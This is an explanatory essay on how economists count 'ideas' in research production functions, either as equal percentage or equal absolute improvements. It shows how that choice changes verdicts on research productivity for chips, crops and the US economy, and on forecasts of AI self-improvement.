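# Counting equal percentage improvements as equal numbers of ideas: the unit of research output in economics and AI

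## What does it mean to count each equal percentage improvement as one idea?

Economists who study long-run growth treat research as a kind of production. Researchers are the input and ideas are the output, where an idea is any piece of knowledge that lets people get more out of the same resources. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) lists examples as different as penicillin, the transistor, just-in-time inventory methods and Wal-Mart. To measure how productive research is, and whether it is becoming less so, one would divide the number of ideas by the number of people looking for them, but nobody knows how to count ideas. It is unclear, for example, whether the transistor is one idea or several thousand, or whether it should count for more or less than Wal-Mart.

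Economists usually pick a quantity that research improves and use the improvement as a proxy for the ideas behind it, rather than counting discoveries directly. They can count each equal percentage gain as one idea (the percentage unit) or each equal absolute gain as one idea (the level unit). Much of the growth literature uses the percentage unit, and people who estimate how fast AI might improve itself have adopted the same equations.

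### Productivity, research effort and the equation that links them

Economists write A for the quantity that research improves. For a whole economy, A is usually total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. If a country produces 2% more with the same workforce and machines, its TFP has risen by 2%. For a single technology, A can be a measure such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre. For an AI algorithm, A is the results per unit of compute (the calculations the hardware performs).

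TFP is calculated as a residual rather than measured directly, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* how much it depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. One estimate they cite has Chinese TFP growing by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004. Another, based on a different series for China's real output, puts growth near zero. Software efficiency has the same problem, since researchers have to infer it from a model or from a few chosen benchmarks.

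The input is research effort, I, which could be measured by a simple headcount. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the central paper on this subject, mostly divides spending on research and development by the wage of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. One advantage is that less talented researchers earn less and so add less to the total. Dividing by the wage also corrects for wage growth. Wages rise as an economy grows, so a constant research staff costs more every year, and dividing progress by raw spending would make research appear less productive over time even if each researcher achieved as much as before.

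An idea production function connects the two quantities. The simplest version, which Bloom and colleagues trace to models that Paul Romer, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in the early 1990s, is

growth rate of A = α × I

where α is a constant. A fixed number of researchers then produces the same percentage growth every year, forever. Double their number for good and the growth rate doubles for good, so a permanent research subsidy buys permanently faster growth. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by research effort. In this model that ratio is just α, and it never changes.

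Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the prediction did not fit the record of the industrialised economies. Research effort had expanded enormously and growth had not sped up to match. Jones proposed a modified equation, which Erdil and colleagues write as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is again the growth rate of A, and θ is a scaling constant. The two exponents do the work.

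The parallel-effort exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the rate of progress responds to more research effort at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results, partly because the wage adjustment already allows for added researchers being less talented and partly because economists do not agree on a better number. When they use 0.75, the declines they find in research productivity shrink by roughly a quarter, and nearly all of them remain.

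The difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how quickly percentage gains get harder as A rises. If β is 0, they don't get harder, and if λ is also 1, the equation reduces to the simple version. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces if β is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if β is 2.

Models with β above zero are called semi-endogenous growth models. Research still drives growth in them, but steady growth needs ever-growing research effort. In the long run, according to Jones (2021) in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, this requires a growing population. If research effort stays constant, A keeps rising without limit because researchers keep making discoveries, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

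Economists often fold the two exponents into one number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. It has a convenient meaning when A and I both grow at steady rates, which takes two lines to show. Write g_A and g_I for the two growth rates:

1. If g_A is constant, the left side of the equation is constant, so A^(−β) × I^λ must be constant as well.
2. I^λ must therefore grow exactly as fast as A^β, which means λ × g_I = β × g_A, and so r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

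If research effort grows by 4% a year and productivity by 2%, r is 2% divided by 4%, or 0.5. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. They accept it for rough estimates but warn that it can mislead when λ is small.

### The convention, and what its authors concede

These equations already include the convention, because their left side is a growth rate, which Bloom and colleagues label the number of new ideas. They call the question of what units ideas come in "troublesome" and settle it by choosing units in which "a constant flow of new ideas leads to constant exponential growth in A". On this definition, an idea is whatever raises incomes by a certain percentage on average, rather than by a certain number of dollars.

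They cite the precedent of the quality-ladder literature, a group of growth models in which each innovation moves a product one rung up a ladder. Jones (in the 2021 paper) writes productivity as A = q^N, where N is the number of rungs climbed and q, a number above 1, is the size of a step. If q is 1.1, each rung raises productivity by 10%. Each rung counts as one idea, so the number of ideas is proportional to the logarithm of A. Counting equal percentage improvements as equal numbers of ideas is therefore the same as measuring research output by the change in log A. Whether real discoveries come in steps of that kind is a separate question, on which there are theories and some evidence from patents.

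Bloom and colleagues call this unit "clearly just a convenient definition" and write that in some ways a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This is a larger concession than the single sentence they give it suggests. The actual title suggests that new insights are running out and that finding them takes ever more scientists, while the alternative says only that exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. The measurements directly support the claim about growth, but they support the claim about insights only for someone who already accepts that equal percentage improvements are equal numbers of ideas. The journal version three years later, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), kept the original title, though its abstract refers to "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply".

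When the working paper by Bloom and colleagues came out, the economist Brad DeLong questioned its choice of unit. In *Should-Read*, a short blog note, DeLong (2017) agreed that things were getting harder on the paper's specification and asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?" Bloom and colleagues set out to test an assumption made in a large class of growth models, that a constant number of researchers can generate constant exponential growth. Only percentage growth per researcher can test that assumption, because it is the quantity the assumption is about. They add that people have reason to care about exponential growth in living standards, crop yields or chip density, whatever one calls it. Neither point shows that a 10% gain today contains the same amount of discovery as a 10% gain fifty years ago, and the everyday meaning of "harder to find" seems to require something like that.

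"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" does not use the percentage unit everywhere. For medical research, it counts the new drugs that US regulators approve each year, and for cancer and heart disease, the years of life saved. US life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, a constant amount rather than a constant percentage, and the paper chooses its unit to fit that pattern. It reports no value of β for the medical cases because "units would matter".

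### The two units applied to the same numbers

Suppose ten researchers raise A from 100 to 110 in one year, and the same number raise it to 121 the next. If each 10% improvement counts as one idea, they found one idea each year, so research productivity did not change. If output is measured by the absolute increase in A, they produced 10 points and then 11, so research productivity rose by a tenth.

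Now suppose the same ten researchers add 10 points every year, so that A rises from 100 to 200 in ten years. In the level unit, they produce ten equal ideas and their productivity stays constant. In the percentage unit, the same work and results count as a 10% improvement in the first year but only about 5.3% in the last, when A goes from 190 to 200, so the team's research productivity falls by nearly half.

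These two paths correspond to particular values of β. With effort held fixed, the path of constant percentages is what the Jones equation gives when β is 0, and the path of constant amounts is what it gives when β is 1. The other cases follow:

| Value of β | Percentage gains from a fixed research effort | Absolute gains from a fixed research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay the same | grow |
| between 0 and 1 | shrink | grow |
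| 1 | shrink | stay the same |
| above 1 | shrink | shrink |

Whether progress is getting harder depends on the choice of unit only when β is above 0 and no higher than 1. When β is above 1, progress is getting harder by either measure. Bloom and colleagues' estimates fall in both ranges, with β at about 0.2 for the density of computer chips and above 3 for the US economy as a whole.

The table also explains why the same author can write the equation in two ways. Jones admits to going back and forth between them. In the 2021 paper "ideas" are proportional improvements, and β measures how fast they get harder. In the 2004 chapter the new ideas of a given year are the absolute addition to A, the level unit, and the equation reads

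dA/dt = ν × I × A^φ

with ν another scaling constant and λ set to 1 for simplicity. A positive φ (phi) here means that past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. A negative φ means that the best catches have gone, as in a fishing pond. Multiply the percentage version through by A and the two turn out to be the same equation, with φ = 1 − β. A β of 0.5 is therefore also a φ of 0.5, and the identical research process is "ideas getting harder to find" in one notation and "standing on shoulders" in the other.

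### Why the unit matters for AI

The Jones equation has become a standard tool for asking whether AI research could speed itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from this equation and defines A as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By the paper's figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency, which all count equally in the percentage unit. In the level unit, the last doubling, from 350 to 700 times the 2019 efficiency, would count for about half of the progress since 2019.

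In AI, unlike in corn or computer chips, A can feed back into I. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the stock of computers is fixed, and algorithms twice as efficient let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A. Putting A in place of I in the Jones equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so the outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β, that is, whether r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the three outcomes after full automation. If r is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress; at exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate; above 1, it accelerates for as long as r stays there. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has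 the same threshold in a richer model, where each extra percent of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, so the growth rate rises slowly if r is 1.2 and falls slowly if it is 0.9.

Because the cut-off is so sharp, it matters which choices of unit can change r. Rewriting the equation in levels instead of percentages cannot change it. Cunningham and colleagues use the level version, asking whether a 1% rise in A raises the absolute flow of improvements by more than 1%, and they reach an equivalent condition for acceleration. The forecast is therefore the same whether an idea is defined as a fixed percentage improvement or a fixed absolute one.

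Erdil and colleagues point out that, for some measure X of efficiency, it may be unclear whether to use X, its logarithm or its exponential as A. They choose the version that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. This rule is sensible, but it builds the percentage convention into the choice of variable before any estimation.

Even a milder change of scale can reverse the forecast if the cut-off isn't adjusted to match. Suppose that r is 1.5 when A is algorithmic efficiency, and that a second analyst uses a performance score that doubles whenever efficiency quadruples. The score grows at half the rate of A for the same growth in research effort, so the second analyst finds an r of 0.75. Both measurements are correct, but doubling the score quadruples the number of AI researchers, so acceleration on the new scale needs an r of only 0.5. If the second analyst compares 0.75 with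 the familiar cut-off of 1, they will forecast that progress fades, when the same evidence implies that it accelerates.

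## Why might one discovery raise productivity by a constant percentage?

Bloom and colleagues took the percentage unit from growth models that economists developed around 1990. Some of these models include a constant percentage gain per discovery as an assumption, while in one it follows from a more basic assumption about how many good techniques remain undiscovered.

The percentage unit depends only on how much one discovery adds to A, which is easy to confuse with how much research effort the discovery takes. The difficulty exponent β reflects both, because the percentage gains from a fixed effort can shrink if discoveries become rarer or if each one adds a smaller percentage.

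### Quality ladders

Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth*, describe an economy with a fixed set of products that firms repeatedly improve, as when the gramophone gave way to the phonograph and then to the compact disc player. Each new version is q times as good as the one before, and q is the same for every product and every improvement. Firms race to develop the next version, and the average amount of labour it takes to win a race is also constant.

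Any one product improves at random times, but the randomness averages out across many products. If 5% of products improve each year and q is 1.2, productivity grows by about 0.9% a year, which is 5% of the natural logarithm of 1.2. Around the same time, Aghion and Howitt developed a similar model in which one success improves every product in the economy at once.

The ladder therefore contains two assumptions, a fixed percentage step and a fixed cost per step. Grossman and Helpman offer a reason why the cost might not rise. When a firm brings out a better product, its rivals can learn from it and start work on the next version without repeating the earlier steps. This explains why research starts from the best existing product, but not why each improvement should be the same percentage.

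Jones objected in 1995 that growth had not sped up as research effort expanded. This counts against the assumption that each discovery takes a fixed amount of research effort, but not against the assumption that each discovery raises productivity by a fixed percentage. A 10% improvement is still a 10% improvement if it takes ten times as many people to achieve. To contradict the second assumption, someone would have to measure successive improvements to the same product and find that the percentages rise or fall over time.

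### Romer's designs

Romer's 1990 model has the same growth equation, but an idea in it is the design of a new product. Existing products never improve, and people become better off because they have more kinds of product to use. Bloom and colleagues therefore interpret A in this model as the number of product varieties.

Grossman and Helpman work through a simple model of this type. Each new design adds to a stock of public knowledge that makes later designs cheaper, and they set that stock equal to the number of designs, n. This gives

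new designs per year = n × (number of researchers) / c

where c is a constant. Suppose ten researchers produce 10 designs a year when 100 designs exist. The same ten will produce 100 a year when 1,000 exist, and the number of designs grows by 10% a year in both cases. One idea is always one design, which is a level unit. Growth stays exponential only because each researcher produces ever more designs, and the percentage that a single design adds falls from 1% to 0.1%.

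Without the public knowledge, the ten researchers would keep producing ten designs a year, and percentage growth would fall towards zero. Grossman and Helpman point to a 1985 model by Judd in which growth stops in the long run.

They also show that the design model and the ladder model reduce to the same equations with different names for the parameters, so we cannot tell from overall growth figures whether an idea is a constant percentage improvement or one more design. We could tell from a count of designs, because designs per researcher should rise over time if Romer's version is right. Patents are the closest we have to such a count, but Kortum (1994) objects in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* that patents per researcher have fallen.

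Surveys of firms also suggest that the ladder describes most research. Grossman and Helpman cite one in which 59% of research spending went on improving products, 28% on new products and 13% on new processes. They add that the 59% may be too low, since many "new" products replace old ones that did a similar job. The survey doesn't show how large each improvement was.

### Random search

Neither model explains the size of a discovery. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) explains it by treating research as a random search. There are many possible techniques for making any product, some much more productive than others. Researchers draw techniques at random and producers use the best one found so far, so a draw raises productivity only if it is better than the current best.

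The first step is to work out how often a draw sets a new record. Before anyone looks at the results, each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the chance that the nth draw is a record is 1/n. This holds whatever the pool contains. The expected number of records after n draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

which comes to about 2.9 records after ten draws, 5.2 after a hundred and 7.5 after a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the total number of draws adds only about 2.3 records. A research team of constant size therefore waits longer and longer between records. For records to arrive at a steady rate, the total number of draws has to grow exponentially, and so does the number of researchers.

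Kortum calls every draw an "idea", good or bad. In that sense ideas never get harder to find, because each researcher has as many per year as before. But the share of ideas that beat the existing technique falls.

The second step is to work out how much a record adds. This does depend on the pool, in particular on how quickly techniques become rarer toward the top of the distribution, which statisticians call its tail. We write z for the current best technique.

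In a **Pareto tail**, the chance that a draw exceeds x is proportional to x^(−k), where a larger k means a thinner tail. If k is 2, a quarter as many techniques reach 200 as reach 100, and a quarter as many reach 400 as reach 200. Given that a draw beats z, the chance that it beats z by at least a factor y is

(yz)^(−k) / z^(−k) = y^(−k)

The z cancels, so the percentage gain from a record has the same distribution however advanced the technology already is. *Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on Kortum's model, gives the average gain as 1/(k − 1) for k above 1, which is 10% if k is 11.

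In an **exponential tail**, the chance that a draw exceeds x is proportional to e^(−x/s). Raising the bar by a fixed amount, rather than a fixed percentage, now cuts the number of techniques that clear it by the same factor each time. Given that a draw beats z, the chance that it does so by at least d is

e^(−(z+d)/s) / e^(−z/s) = e^(−d/s)

Again z cancels, but this time the constant quantity is the absolute gain, which averages s.

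If the pool is instead **uniform below a ceiling**, every productivity level up to the ceiling is equally common. A draw that beats z is equally likely to land anywhere between z and the ceiling, so on average a record removes half of the remaining gap.

The table compares the three pools, with numbers chosen so that they agree at the start.

| Pool of techniques | Average new best after 100 | Average new best after 110 | Effect of doubling the total number of draws | What an average record achieves at any stage |
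|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail, k = 11 | 110 | 121 | raises the best by about 6.5% | the same percentage gain |
| Exponential tail, s = 10 | 110 | 120 | adds about 6.9 | the same absolute gain |
| Uniform, ceiling at 120 | 110 | 115 | roughly halves the gap to 120 | the same share of the remaining gap |

In this model, the natural unit of discovery depends on the tail of undiscovered possibilities. If the tail is Pareto, counting equal percentage gains amounts to counting records. If it is exponential, counting equal absolute gains does, and near a ceiling neither method works. The first two cases would probably be hard to tell apart from a short run of data, since in the table they differ by one point in 120 after two records.

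### Does the search model justify the percentage unit?

Kortum also proves the converse, that only a Pareto tail makes the percentage gain from a record independent of the current state of the art. Only an exponential tail makes the absolute gain independent of it, and the two results are equivalent because the logarithm of a Pareto draw follows an exponential distribution.

In the search model, the constant percentage step follows from a Pareto tail, which Kortum chose because it produces that step. He started from the observation that US patenting had stayed roughly flat while productivity grew at a steady rate. If each patent is a record, the average patent must have been a constant percentage improvement, and only a Pareto tail allows that. Fitting a model to data this way is reasonable, but citing the model as independent support for the percentage unit would be circular.

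There is little independent evidence about the tail itself. Kortum mentions an earlier study by Scherer that fitted a Pareto distribution to the value patent owners received, but the model concerns the value to society. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds the Pareto assumption "slightly uncomfortable". Economists have explained the Pareto patterns in city sizes, incomes and wealth as results of growth, so it is awkward to have to assume a Pareto pattern to explain growth.

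Kortum's model can also be put in the form of the Jones equation. With I draws a year, each has a chance proportional to A^(−k) of beating the current best, and a record adds a constant percentage on average, so

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−k) × I

This is the Jones equation with λ equal to 1 and β equal to k, so the returns to research, r, are 1/k. The value of k now determines both the size of a discovery and the rate at which discoveries become rarer. With an exponential tail, no fixed β would fit the Jones equation, because β would keep rising as A rose. A steady rise in β over a long record of progress would therefore be evidence against the Pareto version.

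The model could also fail by implying implausibly large records, since the size of a record depends on r. Between 1957 and 1989, the number of scientists and engineers in US industrial research grew by 3.6% a year, while productivity in private business grew by 1.3% a year. Kortum's estimate from these figures amounts to an r of 0.36. With that r, the formula for the average gain implies that each record would improve a typical product by 56% on average. The median improvement would be 28%. These are very large steps for ordinary patents, though they would be less surprising if a "product" in the model is a broad category.

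Kortum's model reproduces the trends it was built on but has trouble matching levels, as Kortum's own check on the amount of research shows. With r at 0.36, the model predicts at least four times as much research, as a share of human capital, as the US economy did. An r of about 0.1 or lower brings the prediction close to the actual amount, but research then accounts for only 10 to 20% of productivity growth.

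Random drawing is a strong assumption. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a set of draft notes on models of innovation, Cunningham points out that if search were purely random, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers usually have some sense of where to look, and each discovery improves it.

*Innovation as a search process* has a version that allows for such learning. Every discovery shifts the whole pool upwards, so the worst technique anyone would try is always the same fraction of the current best. A constant number of researchers then finds records at a constant rate, and growth never slows. This is the quality ladder with β at zero. Assuming that each rung takes the same amount of research therefore means assuming that discoveries improve the pool as fast as they use it up. The fixed size of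 each rung still depends on the Pareto tail.

### Jones's recipes

Steady exponential growth does not require a Pareto tail, so it is not evidence for one. Jones shows this by changing the number of draws in the search model. In this version, ideas are recipes that include or leave out each available ingredient. With m ingredients there are 2^m recipes, which is about a million for 20 ingredients and a billion for 30. Most of these recipes are probably useless.

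Suppose that the productivity of recipes has an exponential tail, so that the best of n draws grows in proportion to ln n. Because m ingredients can be combined into 2^m recipes, and the logarithm of 2^m is m × ln 2, the productivity of the best recipe grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. If a growing research workforce raises the number of ingredients by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% a year. If the number of draws instead grew at a steady exponential rate, productivity would rise by the same amount each year and its percentage growth would fade.

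Each record in this economy still adds a constant amount to productivity rather than a constant percentage. In the simplest version, each researcher tests the same number of new ingredients every year. Adding an ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which produces about 0.69 records on average and, with s at 10 as in the table, raises productivity by about 6.9 points. The thousandth ingredient adds as much on average as the tenth. Research productivity is therefore constant in the level unit and falls in the percentage unit, with a β of 1.

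Jones also co-wrote the paper by Bloom and colleagues. Someone who applied its method for measuring the real economy to this one would conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, even though each researcher finds as many record-breaking recipes per year as before and each record still adds as much to productivity.

The tail still matters in the recipe model. A normal distribution (a bell curve) also gives steady growth, at half the rate at which ingredients grow. If the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed instead, growth accelerates without limit. If the tail is much thinner than the exponential, productivity grows linearly. Steady growth requires the tail to match the speed at which researchers work through it, and many combinations of the two meet this condition.

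Jones also finds a distribution that reproduces Romer's equation, in which a constant number of researchers drawing from a fixed pool produces constant percentage growth. The distribution must have an extremely fat tail, with the logarithm of productivity following a Pareto distribution. That would imply much more inequality in firm sizes than economists observe, and Jones offers it only to illustrate the method.

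The flow of new records could help distinguish Kortum's version from Jones's. It should be constant if each record is a percentage improvement, and grow exponentially if each adds a fixed amount. Jones reads the longer run of patent data as favouring a growing flow.

The percentage step does better on the other test, the markup, which is the percentage by which firms can price above cost. The firm with the best technique can set a markup only as large as its percentage lead over the second-best technique. That lead stays stable with a Pareto tail, but with an exponential tail only the absolute lead does, so the percentage lead shrinks and markups should fall towards zero. Jones concedes that shrinking markups do not match the facts and that the recipe model needs a separate theory of markups.

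A more basic worry is that nobody could test 2^m recipes. Jones replies that researchers can discard bad recipes such as chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore almost all legal moves, and need to test only the few promising ones. The recipe model also partly answers the caveman objection, because ideas become ingredients for later ones. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor.

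### Picking apples

Kortum and Jones treat research as a search for ever better techniques. In software it is often more natural to think of research as removing waste. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, picture the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. The apples still on the tree are the inefficiencies that remain. People search the tree at random, so the more apples they have already picked, the less often they come across a new one. After an amount of human effort x, the share of apples remaining is

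e^(−hx)

where h is the rate at which people find unpicked apples. Each unit of effort removes the same fraction of whatever is left.

Suppose a program has 1,000 inefficiencies that each waste an hour of compute, and each month of work removes a tenth of those that remain. The first month's work saves 100 hours, the second's 90 and the third's 81. If the program uses no other compute, the total it needs falls by 10% every month. Efficiency, the inverse of that total, therefore grows at a constant rate for constant effort, which means β is zero.

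The derivation here gives a constant percentage improvement per month of effort, not per discovery. Each apple saves one hour, which is 0.1% of the remaining time when 1,000 hours remain and 1% when 100 remain. Research productivity falls by a tenth each month when measured in apples, but stays constant when measured in percentages. In Jones's recipe economy, by contrast, the number of discoveries stayed constant and the percentage measure fell.

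The result rests on strong assumptions. All of the compute must be removable, because percentage savings shrink if some of it is unavoidable. The search must also be random. If researchers can spot the largest savings and take them first, a month's work will save a smaller percentage later than it did at the start. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people direct their attention in practice, and are unsure how much difference this would make. If the model is right, a plot of the logarithm of the compute still needed against cumulative human effort should be a straight line. A line that flattens would contradict the model. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small language model faster, record the kind of data needed to check this.

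Cunningham and Shetty also show how to fit the apple tree into the Jones equation with any positive β by changing what A stands for. If A is the inverse of the remaining compute, β is zero. If A is the logarithm of that inverse, the same tree and pickers give a β of 1, and other powers of the logarithm give other values. The model therefore can't support a particular β until someone has decided, on other grounds, which measure of efficiency matters.

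The model is mainly meant to compare people with AI agents, which can work on an algorithm by themselves but reach only the lower apples. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the tree. Working alone, they quickly cut the waste from 100 to 40 but can't cut it further, however long they run. Their percentage savings per unit of effort fall towards zero, while people's savings on the same tree stay constant.

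This creates a problem for any idea production function with a single A. Consider two programs that each have 40 units of waste left. People optimised the first, removing easy and hard waste evenly, so agents can still remove 24 units, or 60% of what remains. Agents optimised the second and removed all the waste they could. The two programs are equally efficient, so they have the same A, but agents can't improve the second until someone builds more capable ones.

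Cunningham and Shetty extend the model to agents that improve their own successors, so each apple picked increases the next generation's reach. Progress then continues without people only if apples are dense enough just above the agents' current reach. Past rates of progress are a poor guide to that density, especially when people did most of the picking.

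## How does the choice of unit change the verdict that ideas are getting harder to find?

In Jones's recipe economy, research productivity stayed constant in one unit and fell in the other. The same can happen in real data. The absolute gain in A each year is its growth rate multiplied by A, so if A rises tenfold over some period, the ratio of final to initial research productivity is ten times higher in the level unit than in the percentage unit. The choice of unit matters little for a quantity that barely doubles in fifty years, but it can reverse the verdict on one that rises a million-fold.

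### Computer chips and the US economy

The best-known case in the paper by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of 35% a year, compounded continuously, held roughly steady for more than four decades. Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind it by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing by the wage of college graduates. Between 1971 and 2014, this effort rose 18-fold, or by about 6.8% a year.

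Measured in percentage improvements, research output stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and by 2014 chip density would have been doubling about every 40 days.

In the level unit, output is the number of transistors added to a chip each year. That number also grows by 35% a year, because it is a constant percentage of a growing total. Effort grows by only 6.8% a year, so output per researcher rises by about 28% a year. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) does this calculation with actual transistor counts, which grew slightly more slowly than 35% a year, and finds that research productivity rose 64,197-fold.

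Counting research effort differently can't reconcile these results. Bloom and colleagues try several measures of effort, whose growth ranges from 8-fold (semiconductor research only) to 347-fold (Intel alone). With every measure, research productivity falls in the percentage unit and rises in the level unit, by more than 3,000-fold even with the Intel figure.

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues base their measure of research effort on national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but includes software, films, music and books. This measure rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Over the same period, TFP growth slowed from 1.82% to 1.01% a year, according to the paper's data files. Research productivity in the percentage unit therefore fell 41-fold, which is the 23-fold rise in effort multiplied by the 1.8-fold fall in growth.

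Research productivity also fell in the level unit, which counts equal absolute gains in TFP as equal numbers of ideas. TFP grew by about 1.5% a year on average, so it roughly tripled over the period. In absolute terms, a 1.01% gain on the higher base is only about two-thirds larger than a 1.82% gain on the original one. Research effort rose 23-fold, so research productivity fell about 14-fold, or still about 6-fold if λ is 0.75.

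| | Chip density, 1971–2014 | US economy, 1930s–2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of A | 35% a year | about 1.5% a year |
| Growth of research effort | 6.8% a year (18-fold) | 4.3% a year (23-fold) |
| Research productivity, percentage unit | falls 18-fold | falls 41-fold |
| Research productivity, level unit | rises about 64,000-fold | falls about 14-fold |

When growth is steady, research productivity measured in the level unit rises if A grows faster than research effort and falls if A grows more slowly. Relative to research effort, chip density grew about five times as fast and TFP about a third as fast.

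### The unit in which ideas get neither harder nor easier to find

The percentage and the level are only two of many possible units. The Jones equation can be rearranged to show which unit would make research productivity constant. Start from the usual form:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

1. Multiply both sides by A^β. The left side becomes A^(β−1) × dA/dt, and A disappears from the right side.
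2. By the chain rule, A^(β−1) × dA/dt is the rate of change of A^β/β.
3. Therefore A^β/β rises by θ × I^λ per unit of time, however high A already is.

If λ is 1, each researcher adds the same amount θ to A^β/β every year. So if we define an idea as a fixed increase in A^β/β, ideas get neither harder nor easier to find. The exponent β, which we introduced as a measure of difficulty, therefore also determines the unit in which difficulty is constant.

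When β is 1, the unit A^β/β is A itself, the level unit. As β approaches 0, equal steps in A^β/β become equal steps in the logarithm of A, which is the percentage unit. (The expression grows without limit as β approaches 0, but subtracting the constant 1/β fixes this without changing the size of any step.) When β is above 1, even equal absolute gains in A get harder as A rises, because each counts as more ideas than the last. For example, when β is 2, the unit is proportional to the square of A, which rises by 21 when A goes from 10 to 11 and by 41 when A goes from 20 to 21, so the later step counts as about twice as many ideas.

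Doubling A multiplies A^β by 2^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as much total research effort as the one before. With β at 0.2, each doubling takes only 15% more effort than the last. Over the roughly 21 doublings of Moore's Law, this compounds to an increase of about 18- to 20-fold, which matches the recorded rise in effort.

Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity (in the percentage unit) by the annual growth of A, with λ set to 1. For chips this is about 7% divided by 35%. The table gives their 2017 values and what each implies for the next doubling.

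| What research improves | β | Effort for the next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Chip density | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 7.2 | 147 times |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Soybean yield, seed research only | 6.3 | 79 times |
| Soybean yield, with crop protection | 3.8 | 14 times |
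| Wheat yield, seed research only | 6.8 | 111 times |
| Wheat yield, with crop protection | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Cotton yield, seed research only | 2.5 | 6 times |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | −0.9 | about half |
| Firms' sales | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Firms' stock market value | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| Firms' employment | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Firms' sales per employee | 1.1 | 2.1 times |

Chips have the lowest β in the table apart from one of the cotton estimates, yet their research productivity fell faster than that of the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to the rapid growth of research effort on chips. Demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra research worthwhile, which used up the easier improvements sooner.

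The crop figures are less secure than they look. Corn yields rose by a factor of only about 1.7 over the 40 years in the data, so the claim that another doubling would take 147 times the effort extrapolates well beyond the data. The result also depends on what counts as corn research. Clancy (2023), in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, describes US agricultural research as roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year, so their growth slowed from 1.5% to 1% a year. On those figures β is about 1, and corn research got harder if output is measured in percentage gains but not if it is measured in bushels. Bloom and colleagues instead count spending directed at corn, which rose between 5-fold and 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, so research productivity falls in both units.

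The firm-level values cluster around 1, where using the level unit doesn't clearly show whether ideas are getting harder to find. They come from firms that Bloom and colleagues could follow for three decades, and they exclude decades in which a firm shrank. Sales can also grow for reasons other than new ideas, such as entry into a larger market.

For cotton, β is negative when research on crop protection is included, so even gains measured in percentages became easier to find. A simple mechanism could produce this result in other fields. Guzey and colleagues imagine a new coating that shortens each side of a transistor by a fixed amount. If it takes 10 nanometres off each side of a square transistor, density rises by 23% when the sides were 100 nanometres long, but by 56% when they were 50. If each coating took the same effort to find, β would be −0.5, because side length is proportional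 to A^(−0.5), where A is density. The cuts can't continue indefinitely, because the side length would reach zero.

### What happens when A is measured on a different scale

A sensible alternative to density as a measure of chip progress is the number of transistors that fit along one edge of the chip. If a chip holds four times as many transistors, twice as many fit along each edge, so this measure is the square root of density.

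More generally, suppose that B = A^k, where k is a positive constant. B grows k times as fast as A, and substituting it into the Jones equation gives

(1/B) × dB/dt = kθ × B^(−β/k) × I^λ

The equation has the same form, but the difficulty exponent is now β/k. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by that exponent, so they are k times as large as before. For the same history of chip research, r is about 5 when A is density and about 2.5 when A is the number of transistors along an edge.

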